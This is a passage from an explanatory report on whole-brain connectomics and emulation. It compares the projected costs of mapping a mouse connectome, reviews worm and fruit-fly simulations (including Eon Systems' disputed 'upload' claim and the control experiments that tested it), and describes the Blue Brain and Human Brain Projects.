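To check the method, the researchers marked some axons with a fluorescent protein and asked two people to trace them without seeing the marker. The tracers took a wrong path in one of 37 stretches of axon, or about once per millimetre. In another test, an expert could connect 93% of spine heads, the bulbs on dendrites that receive most excitatory synapses, to the right dendrite or at least to an unambiguous one. The method also shows details that electron microscopy usually misses, namely molecules that help distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and a protein that forms gap junctions between certain glial cells.

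LICONN's main weakness is speed. Imaging the largest block, 0.95 million cubic micrometres (about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre), took 6.5 hours. A mouse brain is about 526,000 times larger, so imaging one at the same rate would take 3.4 million hours, or 390 microscope-years, compared with 79–158 for a multi-beam electron microscope. To finish in five years, a laboratory would need 78 confocal microscopes running continuously. The expanded brain would also fill nearly two litres.

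A faster light microscope could change this comparison. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, which has an author at E11 Bio, considers light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once. In one experiment, researchers expanded a mouse's olfactory bulb twofold and imaged it in ten days, removing each layer of gel after imaging it. They could reconstruct axons but not all dendrites and synapses. The paper assumes 4.5-fold expansion would be enough for a full connectome. One microscope could image a whole mouse brain in about five years if it scanned the larger gel at the same speed. Nobody has yet shown that the images would be good enough to trace.

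### Comparing the forecasts

Published prices for a mouse connectome differ mostly in what they assume about proofreading.

| Source | Price | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, with E11 Bio's segmentation costs | $8–22 billion | People correct the errors of 2023 software |
| Asimov Press | $10 billion over 15 years | Same as Wellcome |
| Wellcome's costs with PATHFINDER's gain | $1.1–1.4 billion | An 84-fold gain holds across the whole brain |
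| Zanichelli and colleagues | $100 million to about $1 billion | Much cheaper proofreading |

Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* attributes its figure to Wellcome, so the figure is not an independent estimate. The third row combines Wellcome's prices with the gain that PATHFINDER's developers reported. The last row gives a rough range for a comprehensive research programme on the mouse, which could include more than a connectome.

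The forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Connectomics researchers helped write the Wellcome report, which recommends the project to funders, so they had little reason to exaggerate the price. E11 Bio has more reason to emphasise the cost of manual proofreading, since its technology is meant to replace it. PATHFINDER's developers measured their own system's savings. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to attract people to brain emulation, and a price that funders could afford would help.

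The $1 billion figure is plausible because it depends mainly on one improvement that researchers have already demonstrated on a small scale. A price of $100 million would be only $1.43 per neuron, less than half of what Wellcome allows for imaging alone. Reaching it would require cheaper imaging, cheaper segmentation and almost no manual correction, all at once. The difference matters for a proposal to map the brains of five mammals to aid AI alignment, which would have to pay for several such maps.

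### Public funding

Public money currently supports steps towards mapping a whole mouse brain, such as the NIH-funded project to map the mouse hippocampus. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* records public support for work that aims to move from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse.

The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the American programme behind the NIH grant, by 40% in 2024, and that a law signed in March 2025 cut it by another 20%. Together, these cuts would leave less than half of the original amount. Davi Bock, a neuroscientist who helped to image the FlyWire brain, told the newspaper that long projects of this kind need consistent and predictable funding.

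## Why has a worm with 302 neurons not been emulated?

The cost of mapping is no longer an obstacle to emulating the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 and have since mapped at least ten more worms, and an ordinary computer can run a model of its 302 neurons. Yet no model of the worm has been accepted as an emulation. The best models reproduce a few behaviours, and their makers had to guess or fit many of the numbers that determine how the neurons affect one another.

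### The attempts

Attempts to simulate the worm date back to a 1991 model of how it crawls, according to a 2025 Asterisk article by a researcher who is trying to build a worm simulation. Two teams published plans for fuller models in the late 1990s but never built them. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement, and its virtual worm responded to a poke on the head. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that gave the right response.

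OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began on 1 January 2010, when the software engineer Giovanni Idili proposed on Twitter, as a New Year's resolution, to simulate the worm's whole brain. OpenWorm's own history lists a forerunner, CyberElegans, a Russian simulation of the worm's muscles and neurons from 2008. By early 2011, Idili and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, had a team. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe the aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology, using a set of modules that anyone can modify.

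The project's 2018 overview, also called *OpenWorm*, describes the two main modules. One, c302, simulates the neurons, either as simple integrate-and-fire units or with detailed equations for the currents through their ion channels. The other, Sibernetic, simulates the body and the fluid or gel around it. Signals from c302 contract the muscles in Sibernetic, which bends the body. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not sense the results of its movements. Recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and the team had to infer other values from related channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot yet follow a chemical trail or learn.

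David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought the missing ingredient was data from living worms. In his project, Nemaload, he planned to use optogenetics to disturb a worm's neurons many thousands of times and record how the others responded. In a 2011 comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were "still an open problem in 2020". He abandoned Nemaload in 2012, according to Asterisk. The forecast was wrong, but it assumed that someone would run the experiments, and nobody did on the scale he had in mind.

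The most complete recent model is BAAIWorm (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and three-dimensional body but adds the missing feedback from body to neurons. The simulated neurons drive 96 muscles, which bend a soft body made of 3,341 tetrahedra. As the body pushes against a simplified fluid and moves, the worm's sensory input changes, which alters the neurons' activity. The simulation of the body and its surroundings runs in real time at 30 frames per second.

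BAAIWorm's worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. When its makers removed the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, the network's activity broke down and the worm no longer moved forward properly. The connections therefore matter to the model, but many of its other properties did not come from measurements:

| Part of the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|
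| Which neurons connect | Connectome |
| Electrical behaviour of 5 neurons | Checked against electrode recordings |
| Electrical behaviour of the other 131 neurons | Inferred from neurons with similar functions |
| Properties of the synapses | Fitted to reproduce recorded brain activity |
| Forces from the fluid | Simplified physics |

The fitting did not require each synapse to match its known neurotransmitter. The researchers compared how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated in the model and in real worms, and reported a mean squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they had tuned the model to reproduce recorded activity, this error mainly measures how well the tuning worked.

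BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons (45%), well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a whole-brain model. A former worm researcher complains in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) that the model can only zigzag forwards and doesn't learn. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) calls the behaviour of both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm limited and often inaccurate, but remarkable given how little funding the projects had.

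### What the wiring leaves open

A modeller who knows that neuron A forms ten synapses onto neuron B still needs to know whether A excites or inhibits B to simulate it. Knowing which neurotransmitter A releases may not be enough to tell. Acetylcholine usually excites neurons, but the worm's SAAD neurons use it to inhibit a sensory neuron called OLL, which has an unusual receptor. Another neuron, AFD, can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect is excitatory because it also releases a neuropeptide.

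The modeller then needs the strength of the connection, which is hard to infer from behaviour because many different combinations of neuron properties can produce the same movement. Electrodes can measure these properties directly, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and only in a dissected, immobilised worm.

Many worm neurons, like many in the fly's visual system, also signal without spikes. To describe such a neuron, a modeller needs a curve that relates every level of input to a level of output, not just a firing threshold. Some of the worm's neurons do spike, so one type of curve won't fit them all. Graded signals do help experimenters, because slower microscopes can follow them.

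Finally, neuron A may release neuropeptides that affect neurons it doesn't touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and researchers have matched 461 peptide–receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptide signaling.

Another difficulty is choosing which worm to model. The 1986 connectome combined images of several animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps show that up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although the neurons that touch each other are mostly the same. Nobody yet knows how much these differences matter for a simulation.

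### Stimulating neurons one by one

Activating one neuron and measuring how others respond avoids most of these problems. In the Princeton experiment that found a poor match between wiring and activity, Randi and colleagues did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the worm's head. Every neuron carried a light-sensitive switch and a protein that glows when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, the researchers shone light on one neuron for up to half a second.

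Only 1,310 neuron pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response, and 11% of those responses were inhibitory. Both figures are probably too low, because the test rejected many pairs that sometimes seemed to respond, and inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the researchers could not simply compare the responses with synapse counts. They built a model of the whole network from the connectome, estimated the sign of each connection from gene expression, and stimulated the same neurons in the model. The model had some predictive value, since pairs with strong predicted responses did respond more strongly on average. Neurons with a direct connection were also more likely to affect each other than neurons without one.

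But the model's R² for the size of the responses was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than assuming that every pair gives the average response. A perfect prediction would score 1. The researchers then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection, without adding any that were missing from the connectome. The score improved, but the agreement was still poor.

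Neuropeptides explain part of the gap. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. In these worms the wiring predicted the responses better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, the response seen in normal worms was absent in the mutants, which suggests that those neurons communicate entirely outside the wiring. For example, the neuron RID strongly activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection. The shortest routes between them rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes. All three types have receptors for RID's neuropeptides.

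Randi and colleagues also used the measured responses to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were better than those from either the synapse counts or the wiring model, partly because the team chose the six neurons whose simulated activity gave the best match.

The added genes slowed these worms to about a fifth of their usual crawling speed or less, and the researchers held them still during the recordings. The responses also varied from trial to trial, sometimes in sign, perhaps because the worm's internal state had changed. Since the researchers stimulated one neuron at a time, the experiment could not show how a neuron combines several inputs.

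Modellers have started to test their simulations against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates a core group of simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map that can be compared with the atlas. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* compares groups of neurons in a wiring-based simulation with groups in the atlas and finds meaningful differences, but the simulation leaves out signals that travel outside the synapses.

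### The proposal to perturb every neuron

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose a much larger version of Dalrymple's plan. They want to measure every neuron's input–output function, which describes how its output depends on all its inputs, including chemical signals from neurons it doesn't touch. They would then combine these functions into a model and connect it to a simulated body.

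An automated system would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a fast microscope. The experimenters would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive switch, then illuminate the whole animal instead of aiming light at chosen neurons. On average, two neurons per worm would respond to the light, and the 10–15% of worms with no such neurons would serve as controls. A second set of coloured markers would identify each neuron.

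Haspel and colleagues say that one such system could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all pairs of neurons together. This is slightly optimistic because the labelling is random. Any particular pair would carry the switch in one worm out of 22,500, or about twice a year, and by chance about one pair in nine would not appear together in a given year. A second year or a second machine would cover most of the missing pairs.

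The amount of recording needed is uncertain. Haspel and colleagues estimate 900,000 seconds, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They convert this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours. The Princeton atlas already contains up to 75 hours, so 250 seems low for a complete model, and elsewhere in the paper they expect to need many thousands of hours. Their case for artificial stimulation is stronger than their estimate of recording time. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved predictions somewhat, while stimulation improved them dramatically.

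The plan has no published cost estimate. Konrad Kording, who co-wrote it, proposed a dedicated research organisation for the work in the Federation of American Scientists' *A “Focused Research Organization” to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions* (2023), arguing that the project is too big for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company, but that proposal doesn't give a budget either. Schons estimates that an hour of neural recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars across species. At $10,000 an hour, 250 hours would cost $2.5 million and 5,000 hours $50 million. Worms are cheap to keep, and recording ten at once should reduce the cost further.

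As of late 2025, no organisation was dedicated to the project. Boyden and Kording (2025) renewed the argument in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, and made the plan more ambitious. They want researchers to stimulate and record each worm, then expand its tissue and map the same animal's wiring and molecules. They write that existing datasets are too small and come from different worms.

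Even if Haspel and colleagues fully achieved their first goal, their model would not cover learning. They limit that goal to behaviours that fit into recordings of a few minutes, such as crawling, feeding and laying eggs. They would also measure most responses in paralysed worms, then use existing recordings of moving worms to check the model.

### A poor map or too little data?

One reading of this record is that wiring is a poor guide to function. The best evidence is that the connectome predicted responses badly even after Randi and colleagues had fitted the strength and sign of every connection. If that is true of 302 neurons, a mouse connectome may reveal much less about the mouse's brain than people would expect for the price.

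Wiring may have seemed to predict responses better in the fly than in the worm partly because the tests differed. Shiu's fly model correctly predicted many responses from the wiring and one fitted number, but Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons would respond at all. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of worm neurons. The worm may also be unusual because it is only one millimetre long, so neuropeptides don't have far to drift. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain.

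The other explanation is that researchers never collected enough functional data. Haspel and colleagues write of OpenWorm that "data was the limiting factor all along". One of the larger datasets from freely moving worms covers about 60 animals and 1,000 minutes of activity from around 150 neurons in the head. Another group pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending these predictions to about two minutes would take some 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate.

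This second reading better explains the failures so far. OpenWorm lacked the measurements to set its parameters, and Nemaload ended before it could supply them. Nobody has collected these measurements yet, so whether they would be enough is still unknown.

The first reading matters more for larger brains. According to Asterisk, light can reach only about 750 micrometres into living tissue, so researchers cannot stimulate and record every neuron in a mouse. Haspel and colleagues accept that measuring the full input–output function of a human cortical neuron, with around 10,000 inputs, seems infeasible. They hope to use the worm to learn how to predict a neuron's function from a connectome that also maps molecules. The worm is the easiest place to test this, since researchers could measure both the neurons' functions and the molecular connectome in the same animal. If the predictions fail in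 the worm, a mammal's connectome would be hard to turn into an emulation, even if it became cheap to produce.

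## How much of a simulated fly's behaviour comes from its brain?

The 2024 fly models have no bodies. Researchers stimulate some of the simulated neurons and see which others respond. In an embodied simulation, the brain model's output moves a simulated body, and those movements change the model's sensory input. Several groups built such simulations from fly connectomes in 2026, including the startup Eon Systems, which announced that it had uploaded a fly.

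A simulated fly's behaviour can come from the brain model, the software that moves the body, or the rules that connect the two, and a video of the fly walking doesn't show which.

### Two virtual bodies

The two most widely used simulated fly bodies run in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and contacts between moving parts. One, NeuroMechFly, is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly and has 87 independent joints, according to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) added sticky feet, odour sensors and eyes that each divide the view into 721 points.

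NeuroMechFly's walking controller is mostly hand-designed, though its steps come from videos of real flies. Six linked oscillators, one per leg, keep the steps in time, and extra rules help a leg that gets stuck. To steer the fly, a brain model only has to supply two numbers, one for each side. If the left legs take smaller steps than the right, the fly turns left.

A controller can produce purposeful behaviour without a connectome. Wang-Chen and colleagues steered the simulated fly past two repellent odours to an attractive one with a simple formula that compared the smells on its left and right. They also trained an artificial network to steer the fly around an obstacle on its way to an odour, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error to increase a reward.

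The other body can fly as well as walk. Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025, *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*) built it from microscope images, with 67 segments that can move in 102 independent ways. They trained its controllers by imitation. The walking controller receives a steering command and information about the body's posture and movement, and produces 59 control signals. In training, it received more reward the more closely the body and legs followed recordings of real flies. The training used about 64 minutes of recorded walking and a billion simulation steps.

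For flight, a built-in generator provides a standard wingbeat and a trained network makes small corrections to it. Vaxenburg and colleagues later froze this controller and trained a second network to steer it by sight through a winding trench. None of these networks uses the fly's wiring, so realistic movement alone isn't evidence that a brain model works.

### Dust on the antennae

In Eon's video, released in March 2026, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and eats. Eon connected the NeuroMechFly body model to the whole-brain model by Shiu and colleagues, one of whom now works at Eon. The two models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours. The table shows the steps of one cycle, using the fly's response to dust as an example.

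| Step | What happens | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae | A rule chosen by Eon |
| Brain model | Activity spreads to descending neurons involved in grooming | The connectome and the neuron model |
| Readout | Activity in these neurons triggers grooming | A link chosen by Eon |
| Movement | The front legs brush the antennae | An existing controller |

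The connectome thus helps determine whether the fly grooms, but not how it moves its legs. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that their model passes this signal to the right neurons, so the grooming in the video adds little evidence about the brain model. A programmer could produce a similar scene with a rule that makes the fly groom whenever it is dusty.

Eon controls the other behaviours in a similar way. The descending neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 steer the fly, oDN1 sets its forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. The choice of oDN1 is questionable, because Sapkal and colleagues slowed walking flies by silencing BDN2 but not by silencing oDN1. If Eon had used BDN2 to set the speed, the same brain model might have moved the body differently.

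The demonstration uses only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and does not include a nerve cord. Eon also fed output from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model into the brain model, but calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

### Did Eon upload a fly?

Eon announced that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure comes only from the proboscis test, in which always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. Human Progress reposted the announcement as *the first multi behavior brain upload*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, made a stronger claim on X: "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

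The company's technical post is much more cautious. It acknowledges that:

- the neurons are simplified, and internal states, hormones and learning are largely missing;
- Eon chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily;
- the model covers only a few senses and behaviours;
- the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Andregg defended the claim by telling The Verge that uploading is not binary and can have different levels. This is reasonable in principle, since a model can resemble a brain more or less closely. But judging the level of an upload requires a scale, and Eon was still drafting one when it published its post. If using a connectome is enough for a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had already achieved one in 2024. The word "upload" also suggests that something of an individual fly has survived, such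 as its memories, and Eon presented no evidence of that.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the simulated body can hide the brain model's mistakes. The walking controller turns even badly timed signals into orderly steps, so a random signal could also produce fly-like movement. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at any moment.

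The first objection is right about how the fly moves, but it is weaker as an account of which behaviour the fly performs. Random signals would be unlikely to make the fly groom whenever it was dusty and eat whenever it reached food. Eon could have measured the connectome's contribution by running the demonstration with shuffled wiring, but its post reports no such test.

Outsiders could not easily run one either. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body. Eon also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although no mouse connectome exists.

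### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Some fly researchers answered Eon with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train two artificial networks around it. One converted the body's sensory signals into input for the worm neurons, and the other converted the worm neurons' activity into leg movements. The training rewarded imitation of recorded flies, and the body learned to walk.

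A worm has no legs, so the model can't have succeeded by reproducing how a nervous system controls walking. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, because all the learning happened in the networks around the connectome. Their experiment shows that a connectome inside a simulated walking fly may contribute nothing specific to the walking. It doesn't directly test Eon's system, which they could not copy because Eon had published so little about it.

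The reviewers for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but questioned how far the experiment supported it. One asked for controls that replaced the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome and some other simple system. eLife published the original preprint with the reviews, and it does not include these controls.

Two reviewers also doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the trained networks may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The worm network might do worse at tasks such as visual navigation. One of the two asked how anyone would have recognised the model as meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's, a question the controls would help to answer.

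### Does fly wiring help a trained controller?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University ran similar control experiments on a network with the fly's wiring. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they used the FlyWire map as the layout of an artificial network that controls the Vaxenburg body. They first trained the network to imitate an existing controller, then improved it through reinforcement learning.

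Three other networks received the same training. One had its connections shuffled but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, another had completely random connections, and the third was a standard layered network with more adjustable parameters. The table shows the average error in the body's direction, in degrees, while the simulated fly walked at 2 or 3 centimetres per second.

| Network | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, moderate turn | 3 cm/s, sharp turn |
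|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The network with the fly's wiring had errors 28–39% smaller than the shuffled one and learned faster. This comparison is better evidence that the wiring matters than a video of one successful model. But the shuffled and standard networks also learned to steer the body fairly well, so the fly's wiring was not necessary.

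The result is also weak evidence about how a real fly walks. The network sends the same compressed summary of the body's senses to all its sensory neurons, so neurons that normally carry taste signals also receive information about the legs. It treats glutamate as excitatory, although it is usually inhibitory in flies. Jin and colleagues found that the wiring still helped when they left out synapse counts and neurotransmitters. Something about the overall pattern of connections apparently makes the network easier to train, even when its signals do not work as they do in a fly.

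Hobbyists have connected fly wiring to even less fly-like tasks. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* that, within days of Google announcing the male fly map in September 2026, software engineers were training it to play Doom and Super Mario 64. A fly has no neurons for pressing a game's buttons, so the programmer or the training has to supply that link. A good score would not show that the fly's wiring had helped unless it was compared with the score of a shuffled network.

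### Adding the nerve cord

With maps that join the brain and nerve cord, researchers can simulate signals all the way from sensory neurons to the leg motor neurons. Minnick and colleagues put their untrained model of the BANC connectome into NeuroMechFly. The leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's steps in the existing walking controller, rather than moving the joints directly.

Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources. They reached 95% of the sources with the measured wiring, but only 18% with shuffled wiring. Minnick and colleagues concluded that the navigation came from the measured wiring.

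However, a hand-written rule did the steering. It shortened the steps on the side where the odour was stronger, multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

Here e is the difference in odour between left and right, on a scale from −1 to 1, and v is the "valence", or how attractive the odour is. The network supplies only v, which comes from the output neurons of the mushroom body. Some of these neurons make flies approach an odour and others make them avoid it. The average valence was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. If e is 0.5, the real wiring shortens the steps on one side by 56%, enough for a sharp turn, but the shuffled wiring shortens them by only 4%.

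Minnick and colleagues recognised this limit, saying that their experiments test whether the connectome supplies the valence, not whether it computes which way to turn. Even the valence may have changed little from run to run, because the mushroom body's average output with the real wiring varied by less than 1%. When they fixed the valence at 1.44 in a smaller arena with three odour sources, flies with shuffled wiring found an average of 2.55 sources, and flies without a working mushroom body found all three.

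*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt this experiment to find out where the navigation came from. The table shows how many of the 32 sources the flies reached on average.

| | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom body disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence from the network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the odour rule switched off, flies with the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk. The rebuilt flies did worse than the originals, which reached 30.25 sources, perhaps partly because Muñoz Arias had to guess some details of the original set-up. But the comparison between the two rows does not depend on matching that score. Once the rule received a suitable number, the wiring made almost no difference to navigation.

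The simulated flies came to avoid an odour because the same number, the valence, changed. Minnick and colleagues weakened some of the mushroom body's synapses while a fly experienced the odour together with a punishment signal. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, which reversed the steering rule, and none of the 20 trained flies reached the source. In the unmodified network, punishment without the odour had nearly the same effect, so the flies had not learned to link the two. They learned the link only in the version of the network that the researchers had adjusted to respond realistically to odours.

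Muñoz Arias also tested what the connectomes could do without such a rule, using both BANC and the male map. Sugar on the mouthparts made the simulated flies extend the proboscis. When a force pushed a leg joint, the leg's sensory neurons activated motor neurons that resisted the push. But neither fly could stand up or coordinate its six legs. When the connectome controlled the wings through simulated muscles, the body tipped over within about a quarter of a second. With the trained flight controller from the Vaxenburg body, it stayed in the air, and a descending neuron could steer it.

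The real nerve cord may be able to coordinate walking despite these failures. The models use synapse counts as connection strengths and leave out neuromodulation, learning and most gap junctions. The circuits for single legs did produce a rhythm in a model that used smooth firing rates instead of spikes. The simulated body may also be wrong in ways that make it harder to control.

### Separating the brain from the controller

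The most informative test is to replace the brain model with increasingly similar substitutes. Muñoz Arias did this for feeding. MN9 stopped firing when he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system or within broad classes of neurons, but kept firing when he shuffled them only among neurons of the same type. It also almost stopped firing when he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts. So in this model, feeding depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but not on which individual neurons of a type connect.

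Such tests need many shuffled networks. Muñoz Arias used five shuffled networks for most levels and counted a result as dependent on the wiring if the real network scored above or below all of them. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still score highest or lowest of the six one time in three. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 39 shuffled networks.

Researchers can also change the body. The resistance reflex survived in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors, which suggests that it comes mainly from the wiring. Walking speed, however, ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second depending on the type of muscle or motor, even though the connectome was the same.

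Replaying recorded commands can show whether a simulated fly uses its senses. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from each run, then played them back with the fly turned 30 degrees at the start. The fly reached only 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when its senses worked normally. It therefore needed sensory feedback, but that feedback also passed through the hand-written rule, so the result doesn't prove that the brain model did the navigating.

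A more direct test is to switch off the steering rules, stimulate one neuron and compare the result with the same experiment in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues found that stimulating DNa01 turned the simulated fly towards the stimulated side, as it does in real flies. The simulated fly turned 116 degrees to the left or 150 to the right. Shuffled networks did not show this pattern. But stimulating DNa02, which Eon also uses for steering, had no clear effect on either side. Eon's fly could turn in response to DNa02 because Eon had programmed that link.

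A simulated fly could behave correctly even if its internal activity were wrong. The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants a model's neurons to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, during a task and at rest. It suggests checking whether the model has a working internal compass and whether its responses change with its internal state, as a real fly's do. For an upload of a particular fly, it would also check for that animal's memories. Researchers have already recorded activity across the brains of walking flies, so they could begin such comparisons now.

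## What came of the projects to simulate mammalian brains?

Simulations of the fly brain start from a measured connectome, but nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain, so anyone who simulates one has to estimate most of its wiring. The two best-known attempts, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, produced useful tools and a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, but no simulation of a whole rat or human brain. Researchers have since run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. This shows that computers can run models of that size, but researchers have done much less to test how well the models match real brains.

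### Promises and a protest

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, mainly with Swiss government money. He planned to build a digital rodent brain from detailed models of its cells, and later a human one. In a 2009 TED talk, he said that building a human brain was possible within ten years.

Some of these goals moved into the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. Schons puts its planned budget at roughly €1 billion over a decade. The project eventually received about €600 million, two-thirds of it from the EU.

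In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more later signed it. They objected that the project focused too narrowly on simulation and that a few people controlled it. Its leaders had just dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core programme. The signatories threatened a boycott unless the Commission reviewed the project's science and management. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project replaced its three-person executive, which included Markram, and put more effort into building shared tools.

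The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having produced about 3,000 publications and technical reports. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* lists the project's main legacies as a high-resolution atlas of the human brain, a shared computing service called EBRAINS, and SpiNNaker, a computer designed to run networks of spiking neurons. The project also supported NEST, a widely used program for simulating such networks. EBRAINS was meant to outlast the project, and *Human Brain Project Partnering Projects Meeting* describes a 2022 discussion among independent research groups about how it could keep serving them.

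Opinions of the project differ partly because people judge it by different goals. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, whose lead author was the project's scientific director, describes the original aim as a deeper understanding of the brain and credits the project with advances on learning, vision, sleep and consciousness. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) calls the results disappointing for the money. He blames exaggerated metaphors for expectations that even talented scientists could not meet. The project clearly failed to produce the promised simulation of a human brain, but many neuroscientists still use its tools.

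### How Blue Brain wired a rat's cortex

The Blue Brain Project's best-known result, listed in *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, is a 2015 model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. By 2024, when the project ended, its researchers had extended the model to 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's total, and 14.2 billion synapses.

The project called this a "reconstruction", but nobody traced the wiring of a real piece of cortex. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the researchers built the model in five steps:

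1. They placed the cell bodies of 60 types of neuron at the densities found in experiments.
2. They gave each neuron a branching shape based on neurons that other researchers had traced.
3. They found the places where one neuron's axon came close to another's dendrites, and treated these as possible synapses.
4. They deleted many of these until the density of synapses matched measurements.
5. They adjusted the ion channels in each type of neuron until it fired like real neurons in slices of brain tissue.

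The researchers also had to use some measurements from mice to model rats, from adults to model young animals, and from two small regions to model a larger one. They used random input in place of synapses from neurons outside the model.

They then compared the model's activity with recordings from living animals. Its spontaneous activity was similar, and its response to a simulated whisker movement had realistic timing to within milliseconds. They also recreated five laboratory experiments, but only three could serve as tests because they had used the other two to calibrate the model. The whisker test was also an odd choice, because the model represents a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers.

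Frégnac and other critics doubted that such comparisons could show whether the wiring was right. The number of synapses matched experiments because the researchers had deleted synapses until it did. Matching the activity was more of an achievement, but many different circuits can produce the same activity. For example, a neuron with 100 input synapses of strength 1 gets the same total input as one with 50 of strength 2. If a model doesn't match a recording, its makers can usually make it match by adjusting one of many unmeasured values, and the recording won't show whether they chose the right one.

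Researchers can test the rule for placing synapses directly by comparing the wiring it predicts with measured wiring. In the MICrONS map, many inhibitory neurons connect preferentially to certain targets, a pattern that a model relying on proximity and average densities would miss.

### The Allen Institute's mouse models

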